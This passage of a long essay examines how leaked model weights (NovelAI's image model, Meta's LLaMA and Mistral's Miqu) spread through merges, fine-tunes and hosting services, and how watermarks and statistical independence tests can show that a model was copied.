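If the merge is then averaged equally with another lawful model, NovelAI's share falls to a quarter. After five equal merges in total, it is about 3%. Anyone who knows the recipe and has the lawful parent can reverse a merge and recover the other parent's weights, as in (0.60 − 0.5 × 0.40) ÷ 0.5 = 0.80. Without the recipe, an investigator needs statistical tests like those later used on leaked language models.

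The makers of these merges often did not hide what they had used. WarriorMama777, who maintains a popular collection called *OrangeMixs*, publishes the recipes with exact ratios and lists NovelAI's files among the ingredients, identified by their digital fingerprints. WarriorMama777 also acknowledges on the page that NovelAI's model data "is also a leak".

One of its recipes shows why the stolen share can be hard to state. To make a model called AOM3, WarriorMama777 started from an earlier merge and added half the difference between NovelAI's full model and its "safe for work" version. The next step added half the difference between Gape60, a further fine-tune of NovelAI's model on sexual images, and the full model again. In most parts of the network the two steps add up to

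earlier merge + 0.5 × (Gape60 − NovelAI safe).

Although NovelAI's full model cancels out of the formula, AOM3 still contains half of the difference between NovelAI's two versions, because Gape60 is itself the full model plus further training. A court could not use the recipe to calculate a percentage for how much AOM3 benefits from the theft.

Later versions dilute the stolen model further. If the merge ratios follow the usual convention, AOM3B2 is 60% AOM3A1B, a variant of AOM3, and AOM3B4 is 40% AOM3B2. AOM3A1B therefore makes up 24% of AOM3B4, before a final colour adjustment. Sogni, a paid image service, offers AOM3B4 to subscribers and to programmers who want to build on it. AOM3B4 is at least four merges removed from the stolen file, and Sogni's customers may never have heard of NovelAI.

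### How many models descend from the theft

Hobbyists often say that most anime models of the period contain NovelAI's weights. This is plausible, but there appears to be no published count of the models descended from NovelAI's, and some model makers could not provide one.

Hobbyists commonly trace Anything V3, the best-known merge, to the leak, but the description file in Linaqruf's *anything-v3.0* repository is only 259 bytes long, which leaves little room to explain which models were merged and how. The model had 711 likes on Hugging Face by early 2025, according to the header of a discussion there, *Update README.md* (2023). The repository was still online in July 2026, although by then users had to share their contact details to download the files.

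The evidence about its successor, Anything V4, is an accusation from an anonymous account called crackedNovelailLEAKmodel. The account posted a complaint, mostly in Japanese, that V4 contained the stolen model, infringed copyright and violated the open licence it was published under. The complaint may well be right, but its angry title does not prove what is in the file.

In another discussion on Hugging Face, *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, a user asked about a model's origin to avoid accidentally building on the leak. The maker replied that the leaked model was not the base but might have been merged in, and that they had forgotten which models they had used. They promised to start from a model that was not "leaked" next time, but thought remaking the current one would cost too much. Some hobbyists evidently cared about the theft, but by then even a careful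 user could not find out which models to avoid.

Likes give a rough idea of how popular the acknowledged descendants became. PromptLayer's page for the *OrangeMixs* collection lists 3,770 likes. A like does not show that anyone ran the model, and one collection contains many models, so the figure does not translate into a number of users.

### NovelAI's own release

NovelAI eventually gave away the model's weights on its own Hugging Face page, describing them as available "for research and personal use". The page was online by 11 September 2024, when a user proposed a small correction to it (TheFresh, 2024, *Update README.md*). According to NovelAI's *Image Generation Models*, the company released three of its early image models in this way and no longer offers them in its service. It later did the same with the next version of the anime model.

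The release carries two licences. Stable Diffusion's original licence allows commercial use, but a Creative Commons licence forbids it and requires anyone who shares an adapted version to use the same terms. Users must obey both, so they may not sell access to the model. A re-uploaded copy of the older merge, *Anything V3*, carries only the Stable Diffusion licence, which allows commercial use. If Anything V3 contains NovelAI's weights, its maker had no right to grant that permission, and NovelAI's later release does not grant it either.

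The official release attracted little interest, with 51 likes by early 2025. By then the model was more than two years old, and hobbyists had long had access to both the leaked file and better models made from it. NovelAI has moved on to a fifth generation of models.

### Who stayed away

Individuals did use the stolen model. Zhang and colleagues used the leak to study a Chinese platform where customers commission pictures from artists. They argue that few people in China had access to image generators before October 2022, and that the stolen model then spread quickly through social media along with tutorials. They collected 197,068 orders of many kinds from January 2022 to February 2023. They compared the change in orders for anime characters after the leak with the change in orders for wallpapers, which an anime model could not easily produce.

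Prices for anime characters reportedly fell by 64%, while orders rose by 121% and revenue rose by 56%. These cannot all be ordinary percentages, because those changes in price and orders would have cut revenue by about a fifth. They are consistent as logarithmic changes, which would mean that prices fell by about 47%, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75%. Some of the effect may come from lawful models, because Stable Diffusion had been free to download since August.

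Nearly all the growth came from personal orders, while commercial orders hardly changed. That would make sense if businesses were afraid to use a stolen model, but Zhang and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. They suggest that the model followed detailed instructions poorly, so it mainly served people who wanted something cheap. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations and do not record which artists used the leaked file.

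Small companies were less cautious than the law would suggest. Besides Sogni, another example is the cloud provider immers.cloud, whose *anything v3.0* page advertises servers for running Anything V3 and gives the model's licence without mentioning the leak. Researchers also used the descendants. The paper *IP-Adapter* (2023), which presents a way to guide image models with a reference picture, tests the method on Anything V4 and describes the model only as a fine-tune of Stable Diffusion. The researchers may not have known of the accusation, or may have felt safe because the model had an ordinary name and an open licence.

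Larger companies seem not to have used the leaked model, and Mostaque's remarks are direct evidence that at least one of them worried about liability. They also had other reasons to avoid it. The market was small, NovelAI's model drew only anime, and the makers of OrangeMixs and similar merges used it largely for sexual images, which many companies would avoid even if they had a licence. A competitor could also learn much of what made the model good without using the stolen file, because NovelAI described its changes to Stable Diffusion in a public post, *NovelAI Improvements on Stable Diffusion*.

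The licensing of OrangeMixs suggests that hobbyists cared less about the theft than about a clear rule from a lawful developer. WarriorMama777 warns that one variant, AOM3A1, is not for commercial use, because one of its ingredients falls under the licence of another model, DreamLike. The other variants contain NovelAI's stolen weights, yet their licence permits commercial use.

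## The LLaMA leak of March 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. It published the code for running them but gave the weights only to researchers who applied and agreed to a licence that prohibited commercial use. Meta considered each application separately and accepted people from universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories.

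The LLaMA models were unusually good for their size. In Meta's own tests, the 13-billion-weight model beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on most benchmarks. It also ran on a single A100, a data-centre chip that anyone could rent for a few dollars an hour.

### From application form to torrent

A week later someone posted the weights as a torrent on 4chan. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates the post to 3 March, while Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* dates it to the evening of 2 March, Indian time. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer, compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and told The Verge that they matched. Pranksters then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's GitHub page, saying this would save the company bandwidth.

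Unlike NovelAI's hackers, the leaker probably did not break into anything. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher, explained why in an interview that he published under his GitHub name, shawwn (2023). While downloading the torrent, he found among its files the personal download link that Meta had sent to the leaker. The link still worked and delivered the models from Meta's servers at 220 MB a second. Presser told everyone about it, and Meta shut it off within two hours. He then took 90 minutes to copy everything to a storage service that did not charge for downloads, and changed his download script to use the copy. He assumed that thousands of people obtained the models this way.

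Presser expected Meta to identify the leaker easily by matching the link to its list of approved applicants. If Meta did identify the leaker, it seems never to have publicly named or sued them.

### The notices and one objection

On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies of the weights, and Hugging Face complied. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, warned users not to upload LLaMA. He also shared the text of a notice that called one copy "an unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties".

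On 20 March an anti-piracy contractor acting for Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice against Presser's repository, llama-dl. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) claims that "all or most" of other users' copies of the repository infringed to the same extent as the original. GitHub therefore applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. The repositories held a script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere, so removing them made the model harder to find but did not delete it from anyone's computer.

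According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which relayed an early 2024 Business Insider report, Presser filed a counter-notice arguing that the content did not qualify for copyright. GitHub then restored the repository. Meta appears to have taken no further legal action, which under the takedown rules was enough for it to lose the dispute.

Meta may have wanted to avoid a ruling on whether weights can be copyrighted, or it may have seen no point in suing over one script while the torrent was still available. The notice had taken down 403 repositories, but one person defeated it by challenging it under his own name.

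Hugging Face also kept hosting other copies of LLaMA, converted to work with its own software, and popular fine-tuning projects directed their users to them. Meta could have asked for their removal but seems not to have pushed for it. The case therefore shows how people behave when the owner objects at first and then largely tolerates the copying. An owner determined to keep its model closed could have made people much more uncomfortable about using it openly.

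### A week of amateur engineering

Many early users thought the leaked model was poor. Presser found that the problem was mostly the settings in Meta's sample code, which chose words too randomly and had no repetition penalty to make the model less likely to repeat what it had just written. He fixed both and published the result. With these changes, the model produced long, mostly accurate passages about Star Trek.

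Memory was a bigger obstacle. gHacks' *Brace for impact* reproduces a post by a user who loaded the smallest model in about 22 GB of video memory, which only the most expensive consumer graphics cards had. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which runs LLaMA on an ordinary processor with its weights quantized to four bits. The smallest model has 6.7 billion weights, which take up 13.4 GB at two bytes each but only about 4 GB in Gerganov's format. Within days hobbyists were running it on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, though it took several seconds per word.

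*Runaway LLaMA* describes other early adaptations. The programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter model on a MacBook, and another user fitted the largest model onto a single A100 GPU. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned LLaMA into a chatbot, and people prompted it to produce hate speech.

Most of this public work carried little legal risk. Gerganov's llama.cpp contained none of Meta's weights, and users were instructed to obtain the weights themselves. Meta had published the architecture and its own code, so other programmers could write compatible software without using the leaked files. The software could also run lawful models, as AUTOMATIC1111's interface could, and llama.cpp later became a standard component of programs that run models on personal computers. Its developers were still releasing new versions in November 2026.

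The approval scheme also gave individuals plausible deniability. Ortega said he had downloaded his copy legitimately, and outsiders could not easily prove otherwise. A copy from the torrent was identical to one from Meta, so a public LLaMA project did not reveal how its maker had obtained the weights. People who published work on a model that its developer had never shared would not be able to plausibly claim they had obtained it legitimately.

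Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that the leak had left LLaMA in "the worst place of all", because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it. That was a reasonable description in the first days, when LLaMA was not yet a chatbot and using it took technical skill. Within a month, however, hobbyists and university groups had made it much easier to use.

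### Alpaca, Vicuna and the delta

On 13 March a Stanford group presented Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. The group used one of OpenAI's models to write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, for less than $500, and fine-tuned LLaMA on them for less than $100 in computing. It published the examples and the training code but held back the weights while it talked to Meta. Programmers outside Stanford repeated the process within days on a single gaming graphics card.

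Alpaca's public demonstration lasted about a week. Stanford withdrew it because it was expensive to run and gave false or offensive answers, so the withdrawal is not evidence that Meta's licence deterred anyone. The group forbade commercial use partly because of that licence, but also because OpenAI's terms restricted the use of its outputs to build competing models and because the group had not made Alpaca safe enough for general use.

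Vicuna followed on 30 March. Researchers from Berkeley and several other universities had fine-tuned the 13-billion-weight LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that people had shared with ChatGPT. The licence did not let them distribute Meta's weights, so in early April they released Vicuna as a delta, a file that contains the new weights minus the original ones. The Stanford group did the same for Alpaca.

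Here is how a delta works for a model with only three weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaMA | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.53 | −0.26 | 0.10 |
| Published delta | 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.00 |

Someone who has the original adds the two files together, weight by weight. The first weight becomes 0.50 + 0.03 = 0.53. Someone who has only the delta knows how far each weight moved but not where it started, so they cannot run the model. The delta has as many numbers as the model, so it does not save space. For Vicuna, the addition needed about 60 GB of memory, more than most home computers had.

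The method protected the universities more than Meta. A user with the torrent could rebuild Vicuna just as well as an approved researcher, because the software could not check where the original LLaMA weights came from. Other people soon rebuilt it and uploaded the complete weights to Hugging Face. In June, before Meta had licensed a successor commercially, the Vicuna team itself switched to publishing complete weights, still for non-commercial use. The researchers may have decided the risk was small after seeing others do the same without consequences.

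Microsoft's lawyers were apparently more cautious. In June 2023 Microsoft researchers described Orca, a fine-tune of the 13-billion-weight LLaMA, and wrote that they were working with the legal team to release the difference between its weights and LLaMA's. Microsoft appears never to have released it. In November the same project published the complete weights of Orca 2, which was built on LLaMA's successor, a model Meta had licensed for commercial use. Microsoft may have had other reasons to keep the first Orca private, such as its training on outputs from OpenAI's models, but Orca 2 was also trained on such outputs.

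These groups had little need for the leak, because they belonged to the kinds of institution Meta was approving and could probably have built the same models from official copies. The leak mattered more to their audience, because without it only approved applicants could have run what the universities published.

### Paying for a lawful replacement

Companies that wanted to sell a product built on a model like LLaMA could get the leaked model for free, yet some organisations spent heavily to reproduce it. In April 2023 the start-up Together and several research groups launched RedPajama, which began with an open copy of LLaMA's training data. Meta's paper had described the mixture of web pages, code, books and papers, and RedPajama rebuilt it at about 1.2 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads). Two Berkeley researchers trained OpenLLaMA on this data, following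 Meta's design, and released it under a licence that allows commercial use. They used computing donated by Google and Stability AI.

MosaicML, a company that sold model training to other firms, released MPT-7B in May under the same licence. It said the model matched the smallest LLaMA in quality, and that training had taken nine and a half days on 440 A100 chips and cost about $200,000.

The cost of training an equivalent model is a rough measure of what a company would save by using the leaked file without permission. Meta reported using about 82,000 chip-hours to train its smallest LLaMA and just over a million to train its largest. At $2 an hour, Presser's figure for renting an A100, repeating those runs would cost about $165,000 for the smallest and $2 million for the largest. The estimate leaves out salaries, data preparation and failed attempts. Even so, a well-funded company could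 afford a lawful substitute for the smaller models, and had little reason to risk a lawsuit to save that much.

MosaicML spent $200,000 both to avoid Meta's licence and to advertise its training service. The replacements arrived quickly partly because Meta had published its training method. A company replacing a stolen model whose training was secret would have to work out much more for itself, and the computing alone would cost far more for a current frontier model.

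The lawful replacements attracted many users. By late June, less than two months after their release, people had downloaded the MPT-7B models more than three million times, according to MosaicML. In late May the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon, a model with 40 billion weights. It initially required successful businesses to pay a royalty but dropped that requirement within days. A cautious company therefore had several legal options before Meta offered one of its own.

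### Before and after Llama 2

On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 and allowed commercial use, but companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users had to request a separate licence. LLaMA and Llama 2 came from the same developer less than five months apart and had similar designs, so they offer the closest available before-and-after comparison.

| | First LLaMA, until 18 July 2023 | Llama 2 |
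|---|---|---|
| Permission | Research only, by application | Commercial use for nearly everyone |
| Requests to Meta | More than 100,000 in under five months | More than 150,000 in the first week |
| Major cloud providers | Apparently none sold access | Microsoft and Amazon from launch |
| Public services | Mostly free research demonstrations | Paid hosting and commercial products |
| Derivatives | No published total | Part of a total of more than 7,000 by late September |

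The request counts come from Meta. They exaggerate the difference in demand because anyone who took the first LLaMA from a torrent had no reason to apply for it, and people knew that Meta might refuse them.

Download counts are also hard to interpret. In late September Meta reported more than 30 million downloads of Llama-based models from Hugging Face, over 10 million of them in the previous 30 days. The earlier 20 million or so would have accumulated over about six months, averaging a little over three million a month. The monthly rate had therefore roughly tripled, but the earlier period includes six weeks of Llama 2, and the total combines both generations. Hugging Face's counts also include repeated downloads of the same file by automated systems.

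The change among companies is easier to see. Microsoft added Llama 2 to its Azure catalogue the day it was released, and Amazon offered it too. Meta said in September that businesses had started more than 3,500 projects with the model on Amazon's and Google's platforms. That month Zoom, the video-conferencing company, named Llama 2 as one of the models its new assistant used. None of these firms could have done this openly with the first LLaMA under its research licence.

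At least one notable service launched before July. In April, Hugging Face released HuggingChat, a free public chatbot that ran on a 30-billion-weight LLaMA. The volunteer project OpenAssistant had fine-tuned the model and distributed it in a form similar to a delta. A company could therefore offer the public a LLaMA derivative under its own name, at least if it charged nothing and Meta did not object. Private commercial use may also have been common.

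Llama 2 differed from the first LLaMA in more than the permission to use it. Meta trained it on 40% more data, doubled the length of text it could handle, and supplied versions already tuned for conversation, so a business could use it with much less work. Interest in language models was also rising quickly in 2023, and software such as llama.cpp was ready for the new model when it appeared, so even an unchanged first LLaMA would probably have had more users in September than in March.

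MPT and Falcon both allowed commercial use before July, but neither attracted a public following as large as Llama's, so a commercial licence was not enough to make a model popular. Meta's reputation, Llama 2's quality and the tools that hobbyists had already built around its design also helped. But quality alone does not easily explain why cloud companies added Llama 2 to their catalogues immediately, since the same companies had left out the first model while hobbyists were calling it the best available.

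### Did the leak create the ecosystem?

Admirers of the leak credit it with starting the open-model movement of 2023, and for hobbyists this is largely right. They could not have relied on Meta to approve their requests for access, and their enthusiasm gave programmers such as Gerganov a large audience within days. People publicly shared derivatives, guides and conversion tools even though almost everyone knew the weights had been leaked. Illegality therefore does not suppress open adoption among hobbyists, at least when the owner rarely enforces its rights.

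The leak explains less about universities' use of LLaMA, since they had lawful access. A wider research release, without a leak, might have produced many of the same tools, though more slowly. Stable Diffusion's lawful release in 2022 had already drawn a large community of amateur programmers.

Commercial adoption fits the opposite view, that companies waited for permission. Cloud providers came in when Meta licensed its model, and businesses that could not wait trained or adopted substitutes. Illegality delayed companies by months rather than years, because the substitutes were affordable and Meta changed its policy. If Meta had kept Llama 2 closed, hobbyists might have kept using the leaked model while companies used something else for much longer.

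The leak may still have made later commercial use easier. Llama 2 kept most of the first model's design, so companies could use tools that volunteers had built partly for people with the leaked weights, even though those weights were legally restricted.

### The senators' letter and Meta's decision

On 6 June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak (US Senate, 2023). They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta had protected the weights so poorly that it should have expected them to spread. Their examples of misuse were modest, such as automated conversations on the dating app Tinder, but they warned that criminals would always be able to use the model.

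The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, which safeguards it had considered, and whether it had sent takedown notices. They also asked whether the leak had changed its policy on sharing models. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, had feared it would. She told The Verge that disregarding a developer's conditions makes it harder for people to release things.

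Meta instead became more open, releasing Llama 2 to businesses six weeks after the senators' letter. It had told Vice in March that its approach balanced "responsibility and openness".

The leak plausibly encouraged this decision. It showed Meta that outsiders would improve its models for free, and that releasing a model this capable did not cause an obvious disaster. A Google engineer argued in an internal memo, which became public in May, that Meta was the clear winner from the leak because so many people were now building on its architecture. If Meta had barred businesses from using its next model, it would have lost some of that advantage to MPT, Falcon and other competitors that businesses could use lawfully.

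But Meta does not appear to have said publicly that the leak caused the new licence. When it announced Llama 2, the company pointed to the 100,000 requests for access to the first model and researchers' work with it, which would have been good reasons even without the leak. It had also begun training Llama 2 in January 2023, before it announced the first LLaMA, so the leak could have influenced the licence but not the decision to build the model. Meta already had a commercial motive, too. The senators noted that its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had called open models key to the company's commercial success.

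## The Miqu leak of January 2024 and how copied weights are recognised

Meta sent takedown notices over LLaMA before it largely stopped pursuing the matter. Mistral AI seems not to have sent any when one of its unreleased models leaked in January 2024, so the case can help show how far a leaked model spreads when its owner shows no wish to stop it.

On or about 28 January, an account called Miqu Dev uploaded a language model, miqu-1-70b, to Hugging Face. According to VentureBeat, someone posted the link on 4chan the same day. Miqu Dev gave almost no information except the prompt format, the layout for text sent to the model, which was the same as Mistral's. Users guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized". Second State's *miqu 1 70b*, a software company's guide to running the model, quotes a tester who found that the model scored just below Mistral Medium, which Mistral then sold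 only as a service.

These clues were suggestive but weak, since anyone can copy a prompt format or choose a misleading name. While the origin was still uncertain, Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, publicly praised miqu as possibly the best open-source language model and linked to a converted copy.

On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had made the old model by retraining Llama 2, and finished the main training on the day it released its first public model, in September 2023. On the leaked model's page, Mensch suggested that the uploader "might consider attribution". The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* also reported that Mistral appeared to have no plans to remove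 the file.

Mensch did not explain why he left the leaked model up. It was months old, Mistral had newer ones to sell, and a takedown would have annoyed the hobbyists who promoted its open models and would not have recovered their copies. A lawsuit would also have been awkward, because Mensch had written that Mistral distributed the model "quite openly", and a defendant could have quoted that phrase to argue that the company had not taken reasonable measures to keep the model secret.

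Mistral's joke about attribution did not give anyone a licence, however. A user could argue that Mistral had accepted the copying, but a company that built a product on Miqu would be relying on Mistral to keep tolerating it. Under the American trade-secret statute, Mistral would have until about the end of January 2027 to sue over the original upload.

### Models built on Miqu

Miqu Dev had uploaded only quantized files, the best of which used about five bits per weight. Most tools for fine-tuning and merging expect 16 bits, so on 30 January a user called 152334H published a converted copy. The conversion increased the file size from under 50 GB to about 138 GB and let people modify the model with ordinary tools. It did not restore the precision lost in quantization. For example, a weight rounded from 0.5137 to 0.52 would remain 0.52.

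ShinojiResearch soon fine-tuned the converted copy to make Senku. A hobbyist called wolfram made two larger models, without further training, by stacking overlapping slices of Miqu's 80 layers. The bigger one has seven slices of 20 layers (1 to 20, 11 to 30, 21 to 40 and so on), for a total of 140 layers and 120 billion weights. The smaller one has three slices of 40 layers and 103 billion weights.

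Another hobbyist, sophosympatheia, merged Miqu derivatives to make Midnight Miqu, a model for role-play and fiction that became one of the best-known descendants of the leak. Hugging Face's *Midnight Miqu 103B v1.5* describes a larger version made by merging Midnight Miqu with itself.

The makers openly admitted what they had used, but they disagreed about what it meant. The most cautious, sophosympatheia, wrote in *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.5* that all models derived from Miqu were "only suitable for personal use" and that anyone who downloaded one accepted the legal risk. In the same notice, sophosympatheia added that "Mistral has been cool about it so far". The page still invited donations.

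At first wolfram also warned that the 120-billion-weight merge came from a leaked asset with no licence. Wolfram later deleted this warning from the main page, although it remained on a quantized copy, and replaced it with a claim that machine-produced weights cannot be copyrighted, so nobody can license or restrict them. American courts have not settled that question, and wolfram's argument does not address trade-secret law. Even so, wolfram credits Mistral in *miqu-1-103b-GGUF* and urges readers to use its "newer, better, official models".

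Senku's maker took a narrower position on Hugging Face, giving up all rights in the changes made by fine-tuning without claiming to own the underlying model. Featherless' *miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024) describes 152334H's terms for a converted copy as a "NOMERGE License", which forbids merging that copy with other models without permission. Someone with no rights in the weights could hardly enforce such a rule, and many of the best-known Miqu derivatives are merges.

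### The argument on the model's page

Users also argued about whether Hugging Face should host the file. In *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion on the leaked model's page, one user asked for the model to be removed unless the uploader explained where it came from. The user thought Mistral deserved respect for its open releases and feared that tolerating the leak would discourage other companies from contributing.

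Most of the replies were hostile. One user claimed that Llama 2 would not exist without the LLaMA leak. Others promised to upload the model again or share it as a torrent if anyone took it down. Another asked Hugging Face's staff to contact Mistral before doing anything, because the company did not seem to mind.

The person who objected was worried about future releases, but nothing in Mistral's later conduct supports that worry. The company kept publishing the weights of some models and selling others. A developer with more to lose might have reacted differently.

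### Who sold access

Small companies hosted Miqu's descendants. In May 2024 unluckyton (2024), in *Anyone hosting this on a service?*, complained that they could not find Midnight Miqu on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts. The model's maker replied with a link to a smaller host, Infermatic, which seems inconsistent with the advice that the model was for personal use.

Featherless, a company that sells access to models from Hugging Face, went further and listed both the converted leak and several derivatives. Featherless' *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.5* (2024) mentions the leaked origin and carries the heading "Personal Use Only". Featherless' *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.0* even discourages commercial or public deployment because of the legal risk. The company probably summarised the makers' notices without considering what they meant for its own business.

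By August 2026, Puter was offering *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.5* to programmers and openly stating that it came from leaked Mistral weights. Some other listings are weaker evidence. For example, FriendliAI offers to rent customers a server for *miquliz-120b-v2.0*, a merge of Miqu and another model, but the listing doesn't show that anyone has rented one.

No large cloud company appears to have offered Miqu or a model openly derived from it. Several had commercial reasons not to, regardless of the law. Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral in February 2024, and Amazon began selling Mistral's models in March, so hosting a leaked Mistral model would have put them in competition with their own supplier.

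### Miqu beside Mixtral and Llama 2

Mistral's own Mixtral 8x7B, released in December 2023, and Meta's Llama 2 70B were the obvious lawful alternatives.

| | Miqu | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | None, but the owner did not enforce | Commercial use allowed | Commercial use allowed for nearly everyone |
| Weights | 69 billion | 47 billion, about 13 billion used at each step | 69 billion |
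| Original-precision weights public | No | Yes | Yes |
| Score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test | 75.5% | About 71% | About 70% |
| On Amazon's Bedrock service | Never | From March 2024 | From November 2023 |

The scores for Mixtral and Llama 2 come from Mistral's own tests, while Miqu's comes from a public leaderboard, so small differences mean little. But a five-point gap still suggests that Miqu, even after quantization, did not lose users because it was worse. Miqu could also handle about eight times as much text at once as Llama 2.

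Mixtral was cheaper to run than Miqu because it uses only about a fifth as many weights for each word fragment it writes. Llama 2 70B is a better comparison because it has the same size and design as Miqu. A company that already served Llama 2 could have switched to Miqu, a stronger model, with almost no engineering. The large cloud companies kept selling Llama 2. This fits the view that they needed permission to sell a model, but they would also have hesitated to sell an anonymous file that nobody supported.

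Download figures do not allow a fair comparison, because Hugging Face's model pages show only the most recent month and there appears to be no published count for all three models in early 2024. The available figures for Miqu's descendants are low, such as 57 downloads a month for the 120-billion-weight merge and 23 for one version of Senku, but they date from long after better models had appeared. Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024, less than twelve weeks after the leak, giving hobbyists a lawful model of the same size and similar or better quality.

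The number of derivatives is a little more informative. Hugging Face's *miqu-1-120b* shows 25 fine-tunes in the model's family tree, apparently counting those made from 152334H's copy. Meta counts more than 7,000 Llama derivatives, but that includes those of smaller models, which were far cheaper to fine-tune. Only hobbyists with expensive machines could work on a model of Miqu's size. One tester quoted on the same page found the 120-billion-weight merge painfully slow but liked it enough to consider cancelling their ChatGPT subscription.

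Researchers also worked with Miqu openly. Hugging Face scored it and its derivatives on its leaderboard, and a Stanford group included it in a published study on recognising copied models. Universities may see less risk in writing about a leaked model when its owner has already joked about the leak. Developers were also unlikely to resent the Stanford study, because the group was investigating which model Miqu was derived from rather than building on it.

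### Watermarks

Mensch could identify his company's model at once, but other owners may have to prove that a renamed or altered model came from theirs. The legal risk of using stolen weights depends heavily on whether owners can prove this.

Mensch said Mistral had put a hidden mark, or watermark, in the leaked file, but he did not say what kind. If Mistral put a different mark in each customer's copy, the mark would show whose copy had leaked. This may be how the company traced the leak to a customer's employee.

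*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of watermark. Some come from the software that picks each word, which can favour certain words in a pattern the owner can detect. They are useless against a thief who has the weights, because the thief can run the model with different software. A more durable mark has to be in the weights. A developer can train the model to give a peculiar answer to a secret phrase, as Banerjee suggests, or add a faint pattern of noise to the weights and look for it later.

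A strong watermark is easier to find and may damage the model, while a faint one may not survive fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that surveys still treat this trade-off as unsolved. A watermark helps only if the developer added it before the theft.

### A test of independence, step by step

Comparing weights directly needs no such preparation. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), the Stanford study that included Miqu, tests whether two models were trained from separate random starting points. Before training, a developer fills a new model with random numbers. Two teams using the same design and data will still start from different numbers, and traces of the difference last through training. A fine-tuned model has the same starting point as the model it was made from.

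The test compares the model's hidden units, each of which does a small calculation using its own row of weights. A layer of Llama 2 70B has 28,672 of them. Their order is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect unit 3 to be similar in two independent models, but in a fine-tuned copy it usually still resembles the parent's unit 3.

The investigator takes the same layer from both models and computes the cosine similarity between every unit in one and every unit in the other. Cosine similarity is high when two units' rows of weights point in nearly the same direction. A program then pairs the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.

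Suppose that a layer has only six units, and that the program pairs 1 with 1, 2 with 2, 3 with 4, 4 with 3, 5 with 5 and 6 with 6. The next step measures how closely this pairing follows the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (h × (h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units, and d is the difference between the two numbers in each pair. Four of the differences are 0 and two are 1, so Σd² = 2 and

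r = 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (6 × 35) = 0.94.

A perfect match would give 1, and independent models give values around 0.

The p-value is the probability of a match at least this orderly if the models were independent. There are 720 ways to pair six units with six others, and only six of them give a correlation of 0.94 or more. The p-value is therefore 6 ÷ 720, or about 0.008. Nobody can count the pairings for thousands of units, so Zhu and colleagues convert r into

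t = r × √((h − 2) ÷ (1 − r²))

and look up the probability in a standard statistical distribution, Student's t with h − 2 degrees of freedom.

They do this for each layer and combine the p-values with Fisher's method, which adds up their natural logarithms and multiplies the sum by −2. For independent models, the total follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per layer. If two layers each have a p-value of 6 ÷ 720, the total is about 19.1 and the combined p-value is about 0.0007. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers, so even modest similarities in each one would produce an extremely small combined p-value.

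The p-value for Llama 2 70B and Miqu was at most 2.2 × 10<sup>−308</sup>, roughly the smallest number that a computer's standard arithmetic can hold at full precision. Two other models of the same design, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54 when compared with Llama 2, as expected for independent models. The result confirms Mensch's account of how Mistral made Miqu.

The test shows that two models are related, but not which came first or whether both descend from a third, so a match would not prove that someone had used Miqu without permission. Any lawful fine-tune of Llama 2 70B is also related to Miqu, because both descend from that model. To accuse a company of using Miqu, Mistral would need more specific evidence, such as its watermark. It could also subtract Llama 2's weights from both models and check whether the remaining differences were similar. A developer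 that had trained its model from scratch would find unauthorised use much easier to prove.

### Fine-tuning, merging and disguise

Ordinary fine-tuning does little to hide a model's origin from this test. Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models with the design of the smallest Llama and correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible. One of the models was Llemma, a fine-tune of another Llama 2 derivative. The two rounds of fine-tuning together used 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself and far more than a typical company would use to customise a stolen model.

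The group also trained two models with the same design and data but different random starting points, and the test did not flag them as related. A false match of this kind would matter in court. Because the test does not link models trained from separate starting points, it also cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another's outputs.

A thief can disguise a copied model by shuffling its hidden units and rearranging the connected weights to match. This leaves the model's answers exactly the same but destroys the order that the simple test relies on. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test. In most modern language models, each hidden unit multiplies two intermediate results, so a thief who moves one must also move the other. The second test pairs up the two models' units twice, once by each result, and checks whether the pairings agree. They should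 agree for a copied model however the thief has shuffled it.

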